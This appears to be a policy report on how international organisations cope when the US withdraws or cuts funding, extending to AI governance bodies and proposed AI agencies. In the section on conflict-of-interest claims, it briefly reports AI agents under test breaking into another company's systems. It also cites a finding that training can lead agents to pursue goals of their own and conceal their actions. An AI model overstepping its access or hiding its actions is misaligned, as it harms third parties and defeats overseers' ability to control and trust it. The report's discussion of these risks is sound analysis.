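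The cuts reduce what the United States will owe. Waltz said they would take $126 million off its annual bill, which is 22% of the $570 million total cut. The other members save the remaining 78%, so they have their own reasons to accept cuts, whatever they think of American pressure. Romero and Patrick accept that the UN needed some consolidation but warn that abrupt, across-the-board cuts make it hard to separate good programmes from poor ones.

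Peacekeeping missions cut their spending by 15% in 2025 and their troops by 25%. The United States offered a further "significant" payment if the missions cut another 10%.

### The sixty-six

The January 2026 decision to leave 66 bodies, 31 of them UN entities, had a smaller financial effect than one might expect from their number, because many are small and specialised, such as those for lead and zinc and for European highway research. The most important, according to Romero and Patrick, are the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), UN Women, the UN Peacebuilding Commission and the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD.

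Some of the 31 UN entities are not organisations a state can leave in the usual sense. The Peacebuilding Commission, for example, is an advisory body within the UN, and the regular budget pays for its support staff. The United States can stop attending the commission's meetings, but its UN dues stay the same. UN Women relies mostly on voluntary contributions, so it loses money if the United States stops giving. Counting all 66 as exits would therefore combine very different losses.

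### Private money for the climate secretariat

In January 2025, after Trump ordered a second exit from the Paris Agreement, the businessman Michael Bloomberg said that his foundation and other American funders would pay the country's dues to the climate convention's secretariat in Bonn. He had helped cover them during Trump's first term, giving $4.5 million in 2018.

This is feasible because the sum is small. The secretariat's core budget is roughly €40 million a year, so a 22% share is about €9 million. Donors would have to find about $155 million a year to replace the American dues at the WHO, and more to replace any of the voluntary contributions.

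Bloomberg's money does not give him the American seat, unlike at IIASA, where the American Academy took over both the cost and the seat. The arrangement will have to change once the United States is no longer a party to the convention, because it will then owe no dues. The secretariat could divide the American share among the remaining parties or keep accepting the private money as a gift. Governments might prefer the gift because it costs them nothing, but the funding gap would reopen if the donors lost interest.

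The IPCC, which assesses climate research for governments, relies on their voluntary contributions to a trust fund that spends several million Swiss francs a year. The panel does not pay the scientists who write its reports, so it could lose expertise as well as money if a government withdraws support. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept government scientists away from an IPCC meeting in China, and NASA ended a contract for staff who supported one of its working groups.

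American universities and a scientific society then formed an alliance to nominate American authors for the next IPCC report. This is closer to what happened at IIASA, because private institutions took over part of the government's role. These institutions can supply authors, but only governments can vote on the report's summary, which the panel approves line by line.

### Where the United States kept paying

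Romero and Patrick consider the American record mixed and sort the administration's conduct into disengagement, disruption, substitution and conditional continuity. The United States has stayed in the World Bank, the IMF and technical agencies such as those for telecommunications, civil aviation and atomic energy. Waltz told senators that if the United States had not invented the UN, someone else would have.

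The US administration committed $2 billion to the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, in December 2025 and pledged another $1.8 billion in May 2026. Together these sums exceed the UN's regular budget for 2026, but they are well below the more than $14 billion that the United States gave the UN system in 2024. OCHA cannot spend the money in Afghanistan, Yemen or Somalia, and its head said he would rather do without American funding than accept new conditions on abortion, gender and diversity.

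For an organisation that depends on voluntary contributions, a donor that sets conditions on its money can be almost as disruptive as one that leaves. OCHA still has American money, but it had to change its pooled funding system to get it.

The administration has also considered replacing the WHO. The US health department proposed spending about $2 billion on its own system for detecting and responding to outbreaks, based on agreements with individual countries. Romero and Patrick calculate that this would cost three times what the United States paid the WHO each year and would leave out data from Russia and China. Their comparison implies that the United States paid about $670 million a year, but elsewhere they give $1.284 billion, which is probably a two-year total. The proposal suggests that the United States still wants some of the WHO's work, one of the conditions that seemed to help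 bring it back to the IAEA.

### Effects on health

Budgets and staff numbers show what the WHO can spend but do not measure health outcomes. The WHO's *Executive Overview* of its results lists funding, staffing and turnover as constraints, but it covers 2024–25, before most of the dismissals. Results for the first full budget without the United States will not be available until 2028.

The 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo is the most obvious test of the smaller WHO, but it is hard to interpret. Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister, said the WHO was not doing enough about it, according to CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO*, but he was campaigning to succeed Tedros at the time. Governments had also cut the aid they gave directly to poor countries, which damaged clinics that the WHO does not run. If the response was too slow, it would be hard to say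 how much of the delay came from the WHO's own losses.

Budi also called the American exit "not a total disaster", because it left the WHO with a budget similar to its budget before the COVID-19 pandemic. He wants members' dues to cover more than half of the budget, and said he would start talking to Washington "right away" if elected. The World Health Assembly will choose the next Director-General in May 2027, when members are also scheduled to vote on the dues.

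## Elections, laws and public opinion in the withdrawing country

One president took the United States out of UNESCO and began withdrawing it from the WHO, and the next reversed both decisions. Whether support survives a change of government depends partly on who has the legal power to stop the money. One American law lets each president decide whether to fund the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), which provides contraception and maternity care in about 150 countries. Two other laws barred payments to UN bodies that admitted Palestine, whatever the president wanted.

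### Money that follows the president's party

The United States helped found UNFPA in 1969 and at first paid about half of its budget. In 1984 it still paid 28%, according to *The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA)* (Blanchfield, Collins-Chase and Lum, 2022). By then UNFPA had a programme in China, which was enforcing its one-child policy, in some places through forced abortions and sterilisations.

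The Kemp-Kasten amendment, which Congress passed in 1985, bars American money for any organisation that, "as determined by the President", supports or helps to manage a programme of coercive abortion or involuntary sterilisation. Congress has renewed it every year since, and presidents have used it only against UNFPA.

The table covers only core (unrestricted) contributions. Amounts are in millions of dollars per fiscal year, which in the United States begins in October of the previous calendar year.

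| Fiscal years | President | Congress set aside | Did UNFPA receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Reagan | 46 | 36 of it |
| 1986–93 | Reagan, then George H. W. Bush | 0 | No |
| 1994–98 | Clinton | 40, 50, 30, 25, 25 | Yes |
| 1999 | Clinton | 0 | No |
| 2000–01 | Clinton | 25 | Yes |
| 2002–08 | George W. Bush | 34, then 40 in 2008 | No |
| 2009–16 | Obama | 50, 55, 55, then 35 and finally 32.5 | Yes |
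| 2017–20 | Trump | 32.5 | No |
| 2021–24 | Biden | 32.5 in 2021 and 2022 | Yes |
| 2025 | Trump | 32.5, later cancelled | No |

Presidents used the amendment to withhold money in 20 of these 41 years, by the count in KFF's *UNFPA Funding and Kemp-Kasten* (2017), an explainer that the American health research group updated in April 2026. The president's party correctly predicts 39 of the 41 years. The exceptions are 1985, when the policy was new, and 1999, when Congress stopped the money under a Democrat. (These are not 41 separate tests, because a president seldom changes his mind. But the presidency changed parties six times, and the funding changed with it every time.)

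Presidents largely agreed on the facts but reached opposite decisions on funding UNFPA. In 2002 a State Department team went to China and found no evidence that UNFPA had knowingly supported coercion. The Bush administration withheld the money anyway, arguing that UNFPA's involvement helped China run its programme more effectively. Clinton's officials had read the same amendment as requiring intent. When a campaign group challenged Reagan's decision in 1986, a federal appeals court called the wording ambiguous and accepted the government's reading.

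Congress could not make an unwilling president fund UNFPA. It set aside $374 million for the agency in 2002–08 and 2017–20, but UNFPA received none of it. Congress was better at stopping payments, as it did in 1999 after UNFPA started a new programme in China. According to the advocacy group PAI, a House committee repeatedly voted to ban contributions even under Obama, but the Senate kept the bans out of law.

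### What other donors did

Other donors became more important to UNFPA after the United States first cut its funding. During the 2000s, the United States provided only about 8% of the regular budget in the years it contributed, and the Netherlands and Sweden gave the most, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.N. Population Fund* (2009). The change took two decades, so it doesn't show that those governments gave more because the United States had stopped.

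In 2002, within days of the American decision to withdraw funding from UNFPA, the European Commission announced €32 million for reproductive health work by the agency and a federation of family planning charities. Two American women asked 34 million people to send UNFPA a dollar each. Their campaign lasted for years but raised only a fraction of the $34 million.

After the 2017 cut, other governments gave more, and UNFPA maintained its core budget in 2019. But it missed other funding targets, Blanchfield and colleagues report. Work that depended on earmarked money had not recovered, and American senators linked budget cuts to UNFPA's decision that year to close more than 100 facilities for pregnant women and new mothers in Yemen.

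Replacement donors also have their own elections and budgets. In April 2021, three months after Biden restored American funding, Britain decided to cut its UNFPA funding by 85%. Britain had given UNFPA about $112 million in earmarked money in 2020, more than any other donor. If the cut applied to that whole amount, UNFPA lost about $95 million, nearly three times the American core contribution it had just regained.

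The American cut to UNFPA in 2025 was much larger than the one in 2017. In fiscal year 2016 the United States had given UNFPA about $55 million, including earmarked money. By 2024 it was giving $232 million, or 17% of all contributions, and was again the largest donor, according to KFF. About 87% of that was earmarked. UNFPA had accepted more American money while a supportive president was in office, which let it do more but also made it more vulnerable to a cut. Other donors would have to give about 20% more to replace the American money, while several European governments are cutting aid.

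### The Palestine laws

Two American laws cost UNESCO more than a fifth of its regular budget in 2011. A 1990 law forbids American funding for the UN or any of its specialised agencies if it gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as a member state. A 1994 law extends the ban to UN-affiliated bodies that grant full membership to any group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood. Both bans apply without a presidential finding, and neither law originally allowed the president to make an exception.

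Obama asked Congress for a waiver so that the United States could keep paying UNESCO, but Congress did not pass one until December 2022. The waiver was temporary, applied only to UNESCO, and required the president to certify that using it would help counter Chinese influence or serve other national interests. The United States rejoined seven months later.

UNESCO went without American dues for almost 12 years, although Democrats held the presidency for more than seven of them. A statute had stopped the payments, and a president who supported the agency couldn't restart them alone. A president can cut off UNFPA's funding within months of taking office, and the next can restore it just as fast. UNFPA's longest gap was eight years, all under Republicans.

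The Palestine laws are more predictable, though. UN agencies know which vote would lose them American money, and their members can avoid it. After UNESCO lost its funding, Palestinian leaders put off applying to other UN agencies. UNFPA has no such certainty. The dispute subsided briefly when its programme in China expired in 1997, but even if it left China, a president could still decide that some other activity broke the rule.

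Even a strict statute leaves some room for interpretation. When Palestine joined the UN climate convention in 2016, Republican senators argued that the 1994 law required the United States to stop paying. The Obama administration replied that the convention was a treaty, not a UN agency, and kept paying.

### What predicts an exit

In about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, states were more likely to leave when their policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when other states had left. How democratic the country and the organisation's members were also mattered, but less. Nationalist governments were not the main cause. This evidence from other countries doesn't support the view that elections decide most withdrawals, although UNFPA's history might suggest it.

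In their later work, which covers 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that countries losing power are more likely to leave. They argue that such a country expects to have less bargaining power later, so it threatens to leave now, whereas a rising country can wait. They describe most exits as attempts to renegotiate, and estimate that governments carry out about a tenth of their threats to leave.

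Most exits from international organisations do not lead to others, but the exit of a powerful state makes further exits more likely. After Britain left UNIDO in 2012, eight other countries left within five years. Those countries may have been following Britain or may have shared its complaints.

These findings are compatible with UNFPA's record because the data cover formal exits, and UNFPA has no membership for a government to leave. A government can stop a voluntary contribution more easily and without notice, so this funding probably depends more on elections. The two explanations also overlap, because an election can move a country's preferences away from those of other countries.

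Abortion divides the American parties more sharply than most international work does. Democratic presidents announced seven of the 13 American withdrawals from formal organisations between 1945 and 2022, and Republicans announced six. A new president does not necessarily reverse the last one's decisions. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement and UNESCO but not the Iran nuclear deal or the Open Skies Treaty, and Heinkelmann-Wild notes that Biden replaced only part of the money Trump had withheld from climate funds.

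### What voters think of leaving

Most Americans would rather stay in an imperfect organisation than leave it. In *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) report four survey experiments from Trump's first term. Just before the 2020 election, they told people that international organisations sometimes fall short and asked what the United States should do. Of those who answered, 65% preferred to remain and 35% to withdraw.

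They then showed about 1,800 people four pairs of invented candidates for the 2028 presidential election. The candidates differed at random in their policy on leaving such organisations and in characteristics such as race, sex and political experience. Some people also saw each candidate's party, and others saw each candidate's home region and positions on the economy and education. Because each feature varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a candidate's chance of being chosen.

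| Voters | Effect of a candidate's support for withdrawal on the chance of choosing that candidate |
|---|---|
| Republicans | Up about 5 percentage points |
| Independents | Down 4 to 5 points |
| Democrats | Down 6 to 10 points |

These effects are modest but not trivial. For comparison, a candidate who wanted a larger government role in the economy gained about 8 points over one who wanted none. Across all voters, supporting withdrawal either made no clear difference or slightly reduced a candidate's support. Supporting withdrawal therefore makes more sense for a candidate seeking the Republican nomination than for one trying to win over independents. The Republican result is less certain than the result for all voters, because in the version that showed party labels it shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers included people who had failed attention checks.

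The other two experiments tested whether the reason given for leaving matters. In the first, held after the 2018 midterm elections, 862 people read about an economic organisation in which American efforts to improve trade had "come up short". Some also read that the organisation harmed national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Among the 479 people in the main analysis, any of these reasons raised support for withdrawal from 12% to 25%. Regardless of the reason given, 42% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats wanted to leave.

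This survey let people answer "undecided", which may be why the 12% is so much lower than the 35% in the 2020 survey, where they had to choose a side. Much of the support for leaving may be weakly held.

The second of these experiments, with 2,826 people just before the 2020 election, better tested whether the reason for leaving matters. Participants read about a candidate who boasted of having left NATO, the WTO and the World Meteorological Organization. Some also read that these bodies did not advance American interests, and others that their headquarters needed to move. The national interest argument raised approval of the policy by 0.14 points on a four-point scale, and the complaint about headquarters raised it by 0.10. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so voters may respond to being given any reason. Only independents responded clearly to the national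 interest argument.

Public opinion gives a president some reason to hesitate before withdrawing from an international organisation, but probably not much. Voters can't defend an organisation they have never heard of, and 53% of American adults in one survey said they had never heard of the International Criminal Court, according to Good Authority's *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations*. Opinion may also follow the government's decision. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow* describes a working paper on the United States and Argentina, which found that signals of withdrawal reduced support for the Paris Agreement, especially among the leader's own supporters.

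### What a new government can undo

A notice period can prevent a withdrawal only if it lasts longer than the government that gave notice. Under the Paris Agreement, no country could give notice for the first three years, and leaving then took another year. Trump's first withdrawal did not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election, and the United States rejoined under Biden 107 days later. By 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so Trump's second withdrawal took only a year. In a country with four-year presidential terms, a one-year notice given on a president's first day ends before the next presidential election. A government can also stop paying during the notice period.

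Treaty ratification offers limited protection against withdrawal. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not specify who may end one, and presidents have long withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. When members of Congress challenged President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined in 1979 to decide the matter. Ratification may also make it harder to return. The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president would need another two-thirds vote to rejoin.

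Congress can pass laws that make it harder to leave an organisation. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. But such a law can't make a president defend an ally, just as Congress's yearly appropriations for UNFPA did not make presidents pay it.

Promising money for several years helps an organisation only if it receives the money early, because the funder can still cancel what it has not paid. The Kemp-Kasten amendment also covers money from earlier years that the government has not yet committed. In 2017 UNFPA still received about $6 million in earmarked money that officials had allocated before Trump's decision. In February 2025, however, the administration cancelled all its existing funding agreements with UNFPA. It restored some of them, but most of the grants were still frozen when it cut off all funding in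 May, according to *United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA)*, a page by the advocacy group Population Connection Action Fund. Congress then cancelled that year's core contribution at the president's request.

A new government can't quickly remove the people and firms at home that use an organisation's work. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of them were on its list of 66 bodies to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that American agencies that value these organisations may have resisted leaving them, although the theory of blocking power also predicts that the country would stay where it has influence.

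Domestic users of an organisation's services don't always want their country to stay on the same terms. When the first Trump administration threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, American election officials worried about ballots from voters abroad, but American online sellers had complained for years that the union's rates favoured Chinese competitors. The WHO also had American users, including vaccine makers that rely on its twice-yearly choice of flu strains, but the United States still left. Those firms had less reason to oppose withdrawal if they expected to keep getting the recommendations for free.

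## Founding documents and funding of the AI bodies that exist

Governments have set up at least six international bodies for civilian AI since 2020. Two belong to the UN: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess existing research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the most capable systems, and a network links the national institutes that test them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, runs the Global Partnership on AI. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

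Only the last two rest on a treaty, and only at the OECD is the United States the largest funder.

| Body | Legal basis | Who pays | Host | US position | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | UN bodies lend staff, and three governments and a foundation contribute | UN Secretariat | Voted against appointing its members | An Assembly vote, or no new members in 2029 |
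| UN Global Dialogue | The same resolution | The UN and voluntary donors | Geneva and New York in turn | Rejects UN governance of AI | An Assembly vote |
| International AI Safety Report | A summit agreement, not a treaty | Mainly Britain | Britain's AI Security Institute | Did not back the 2026 edition | A British spending decision |
| Network of national institutes | Joint statements | Each government pays for its own institute | None, but Britain coordinates | Member | Members ending joint tests |
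| Global Partnership on AI | An arrangement within the OECD, which has a treaty | Mainly OECD members | OECD, Paris | Member | A decision by its members |
| WAICO | Agreement signed in July 2026 | Unclear, but probably mainly China | Shanghai | Not a member | Loss of Chinese support |

### A panel without a budget line

The General Assembly created the two UN bodies on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The United States could have demanded one. At the same meeting, the country forced a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and lost 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

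The United States voted against the panel's proposed members in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and the other 72 member states did not vote. The vote decided only the panel's membership. The news agency AP reported that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and objected to how the UN had chosen its members. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies.

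The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can't set rules or recommend particular policies, and its findings don't need approval from the UN or its member states, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The United States therefore can't block the panel's reports by withholding approval, as it might with the UN climate panel's summaries, but the reports don't oblige it to do anything either. This may be why it has done little more than vote against the panel and criticise it.

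The UN General Assembly provided no new money in the panel's founding document, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources". It also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

In 2024, when UN members proposed a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, the Secretary-General submitted a formal statement of the budget consequences, *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39*. There seems to be no equivalent statement for the later AI panel.

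The panel has no budget line, so it receives no assessed contributions that the United States could withhold. But American dues help pay for the UN Secretariat, so the UN's cash shortage still affects the people who support the panel. In February 2026 a journalist asked António Guterres how a UN so short of money could support the panel. He said he had "no doubt" that it would find funding, according to a UN transcript. The panel published its first report on 1 July.

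### Borrowed staff and four donors

The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names 21 people in the secretariat. Nine work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the work, and two of them handle fundraising and logistics. Three from the UN University help with editing and drafting. The other nine are rapporteurs: three from UNESCO, two each from the UN's telecommunications agency and its human rights office, and one each from UNIDO and the UN department that runs peacekeeping.

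This arrangement costs the panel little but makes it vulnerable to cuts elsewhere. Four of the nine rapporteurs come from UNESCO and UNIDO, which the United States is leaving or has left. The UN University is among the 66 bodies on the American list. An agency that is dismissing its own staff may be less willing to lend people to another project, so the United States could weaken the panel without acting against it.

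The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American foundation whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Neither the United States nor China is a donor. The secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without the donors' money and in-kind help.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel names these donors but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Without the amounts, we cannot tell which donor is the largest or how badly its departure would hurt the panel. They recommend a pooled fund, so that no government's money pays for a particular report. If the fund held some reserves, it would also give the panel time to adjust when a donor left.

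They also want a clearer separation between the panel and the UN technology office, which has its own policy aims. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments did not want that office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN bodies. They got both. Oweke adds that UN bodies compete over AI mandates because donors are giving less, which may give an agency reason to lend the panel staff but also to want control of it.

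### The conflict-of-interest claims

On 21 September 2026 the panel released its first short brief, on an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) claimed in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Byline Times, the British outlet that published the investigation, presented the UN's reply as an acknowledgement of "conflicts" of interest.

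The founding resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and while they serve, but it does not exclude everyone who has a conflict. The UN could therefore acknowledge that conflicts exist without conceding that anyone broke a rule or that the findings are biased.

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident showed that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked, and current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. OpenAI had little to gain from that conclusion, so the brief is poor evidence that the panel protects AI companies.

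Funders could influence the choice of topics more easily than the conclusions. Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel's first report emphasised the most advanced systems and catastrophic risks over the everyday harms of existing AI. They do not doubt the members' integrity, but they note that these priorities match the research interests of some prominent members. One innocent explanation is that experts tend to study what they think is important.

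Better disclosure would make the claims easier to judge. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' interests, while the UN climate panel has a committee review its own experts' interests confidentially. As of July, the AI panel had not published its members' individual declarations. The AI panel has little protection except its reputation, which opponents can attack without cutting any funding.

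### How the UN bodies could end

The General Assembly can reconsider both UN bodies at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The United States has one vote there and no veto, and after a vote of 117 to 2, it is unlikely to find a majority for closing the panel.

Inaction could have the same effect. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington notes that the members' terms end on 11 February 2029. If the Assembly appointed no successors, the panel would have no experts. The panel could also keep its members but lose the donors and borrowed staff it needs to turn their work into reports.

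The Global Dialogue needs even less money. It meets for at most two days a year, alongside UN events that would take place anyway. The first was in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. Voluntary contributions can pay for delegates from poorer countries to attend, so a fall in donations would probably reduce attendance before it stopped the meetings.

The dialogue is more likely to continue for years while achieving little than to end, because it has no power to regulate and its meetings cost little. The co-chairs of the 2027 dialogue are supposed to help governments agree on priorities for AI governance, and whether governments do agree will be a better test of the dialogue than whether the meeting takes place.

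### A report that depends on Britain

The International AI Safety Report grew out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It has no founding treaty or membership dues. According to the UK government, the secretariat for the 2024 interim edition was a British government team at the AI Safety Institute, plus one person from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British institute, since renamed, still hosts the secretariat.

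The International AI Safety Report depends more on Britain than on the United States. Its second full edition came out in February 2026 without United States backing. If Britain stopped supporting it, somebody else would have to supply the staff and probably most of the money, with no notice period in which to arrange this.

The UN panel might be able to take over some of the work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists Balaraman Ravindran, who also serves on the UN panel, as India's representative. This overlap would help if either the report or the UN panel closed, but not if both lost the same experts or if governments decided they didn't need to support two such similar reports.

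### The institutes change their names

Britain's Conservative government opened the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the new Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

The Biden administration had created an American AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for risks to national security, but its job now includes opposing foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome for American companies. Neither government needed a new law to change its institute's remit.

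The joint work continued through both changes. The two institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and they kept working with both companies in 2025 under their new names. The new governments may have found it easier to agree on national security than on the wider subject of safety. American officials also wanted this work for their own purposes, as they did the IAEA's nuclear inspections.

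The wider network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members and the United States as chair. Its members test models together and compare their methods. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, and the United States remained a member.

All three names have lost the word "safety". The change may have helped keep the United States in the network while requiring almost nothing of the other members, much as the ILO's members once won the United States back by changing how they voted. But a narrower remit may also have weakened the network, even though no government left.

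The network has no common budget that would shrink if a member left. The other members could still run tests together without the American centre, but they would lose a partner in the country where most of the leading companies are based. If Britain left, they would lose their coordinator and one of the most experienced institutes.

### The OECD's partnership

Of the six bodies, the Global Partnership on AI most resembles the older agencies. Governments launched it in 2020, during Trump's first term, with the United States as a founding member. In 2024 they merged it with the OECD's work on AI. The OECD has a treaty and a permanent staff, and the United States pays just under a fifth of its members' dues.

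If the United States left the OECD, other members' dues would rise by somewhat less than a quarter, by the earlier formula. The OECD treaty requires a year's notice, so members would have time to decide whether to pay more or cut programmes. The United States could also leave only the AI partnership, which would hurt the OECD's finances much less.

The United States looks less likely to leave the OECD than most UN bodies. The OECD was not on the list of 66. Its members normally decide by consensus, so the United States can block what it dislikes, and the theory of blocking power predicts that a state with that power will stay. The OECD also fits the administration's stated preference for working with "like-minded nations" on AI.

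### China's organisation in Shanghai

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The United States has never been a member. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that the organisation is independent of the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

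How WAICO's members will share its costs is unclear, but China's economy is far larger than any other founder's. If members paid in proportion to their UN dues, with no cap on any one share, China would probably owe more than three-quarters of the budget. If China then left, the other members' bills would at least quadruple to maintain the budget. WAICO could therefore depend on its largest funder far more heavily than the WHO or UNESCO ever depended on the United States.

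China has strong reasons to keep paying, since it proposed the organisation, hosts it and gains influence from it. If China's priorities changed, none of the other members could easily replace the money, and an organisation based in Shanghai might find it hard to continue against its host's wishes.

China has not had to choose between WAICO and the UN, and it voted for the UN panel's members. But it has put its diplomatic effort into founding its own organisation, while Germany, Japan and Spain help fund the UN's. Under leadership transition theory, China would be an alternative leader at the UN panel only if it started to supply money or access there.

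### Access instead of money

The United States could damage UNESCO and the WHO by withholding its money. It never became the main funder of the UN panel, so its influence there comes from what American companies own and know. The panel's first report cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. The bauxite association had a similar problem when Australia left.

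Access to AI models can disappear quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched the models off worldwide. The order followed a report, which Anthropic disputed, that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. Tucker and colleagues put the suspension at 18 days and note that officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion.

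The order did not target any international body, but a similar one would cover most of the panel, since 38 of its 40 members come from other countries.

The panel could continue without direct access to models, because its mandate is to review existing research, not to run tests. But if researchers outside the United States couldn't study the newest models, the panel would eventually have fewer independent results to review and would have to rely more on what the companies say about themselves, which Tucker and colleagues think it already does too much. Losing access would affect the network of institutes sooner, because testing models is its main work.

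Experts are easier to replace than models. The resolution allows at most two panel members of any nationality, and the two Americans are academics who serve in a personal capacity. Oweke counts another four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. If all six resigned under pressure, the panel would lose much of its knowledge of how those companies work but keep 34 of its 40 members.

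Withholding access to American models also costs the United States more than withholding dues. Not paying the UN saves the government money, at least for a while, whereas keeping foreigners from using American models takes customers away from American companies and may send some of those customers to Chinese competitors. A long general ban is therefore unlikely. A less costly option would be to let companies sell their models abroad but discourage them from giving outside researchers the deeper access that safety testing requires.

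## Proposed AI agencies compared with the record

Existing AI bodies mostly review research, compare tests and hold meetings. Several proposals would give an international staff powers or resources that only governments can grant, such as entry to data centres, a supply of chips or a say over which models companies may sell.

Two surveys from 2023 set out the main options. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, describes four possible bodies: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and check compliance, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Duncan Snidal, who had challenged hegemonic stability theory in 1985, was a co-author. *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, sorts a larger literature into seven models. The UN panel now does roughly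 the work of the commission, but nobody has set up the organisation to check compliance or the joint research project.

### Inspectors on the IAEA model

The proposal with the most government support comes from Finland and Norway. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, they and more than 20 other countries called for mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI. *Look to the Skies*, an essay that favours civil aviation as a model, counts more than 30 backers but describes a weaker text, in which governments would build on existing UN mechanisms while exploring whether they need a new institution. On that account, they have not yet agreed to create one.

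In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, as supporters of AI agencies often do. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

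An AI inspectorate would also differ from the IAEA in where it inspects, which matters more if the largest funder leaves. The IAEA's main inspection duties fall on countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States pays a quarter of the budget but has few sites that inspectors must see. When it suspended its participation in 1982, inspectors could still visit most of the sites they had to inspect. An AI inspectorate would have to do much of its work inside the United States. The American interest in inspecting other countries helped bring the United States back to the IAEA, but with an AI inspectorate that interest would compete with a strong interest in keeping inspectors out of American companies.

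### A laboratory on the CERN model

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where governments share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European-led laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. The safety project that Ho and colleagues described would instead bring leading researchers together and give them the computing power and model access they need for safety research.

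The United States has never been a member of CERN, so a joint laboratory can do first-rate work without American dues. But particle physicists do not have to compete with a richer private laboratory that builds a bigger machine every year. ITER's partners saved their project by halving its cost after the Americans left, and they could still answer most of their scientific questions with the smaller reactor. An AI laboratory that halved its computing budget might still do useful safety research on older or smaller models, but it could hardly stay at the frontier.

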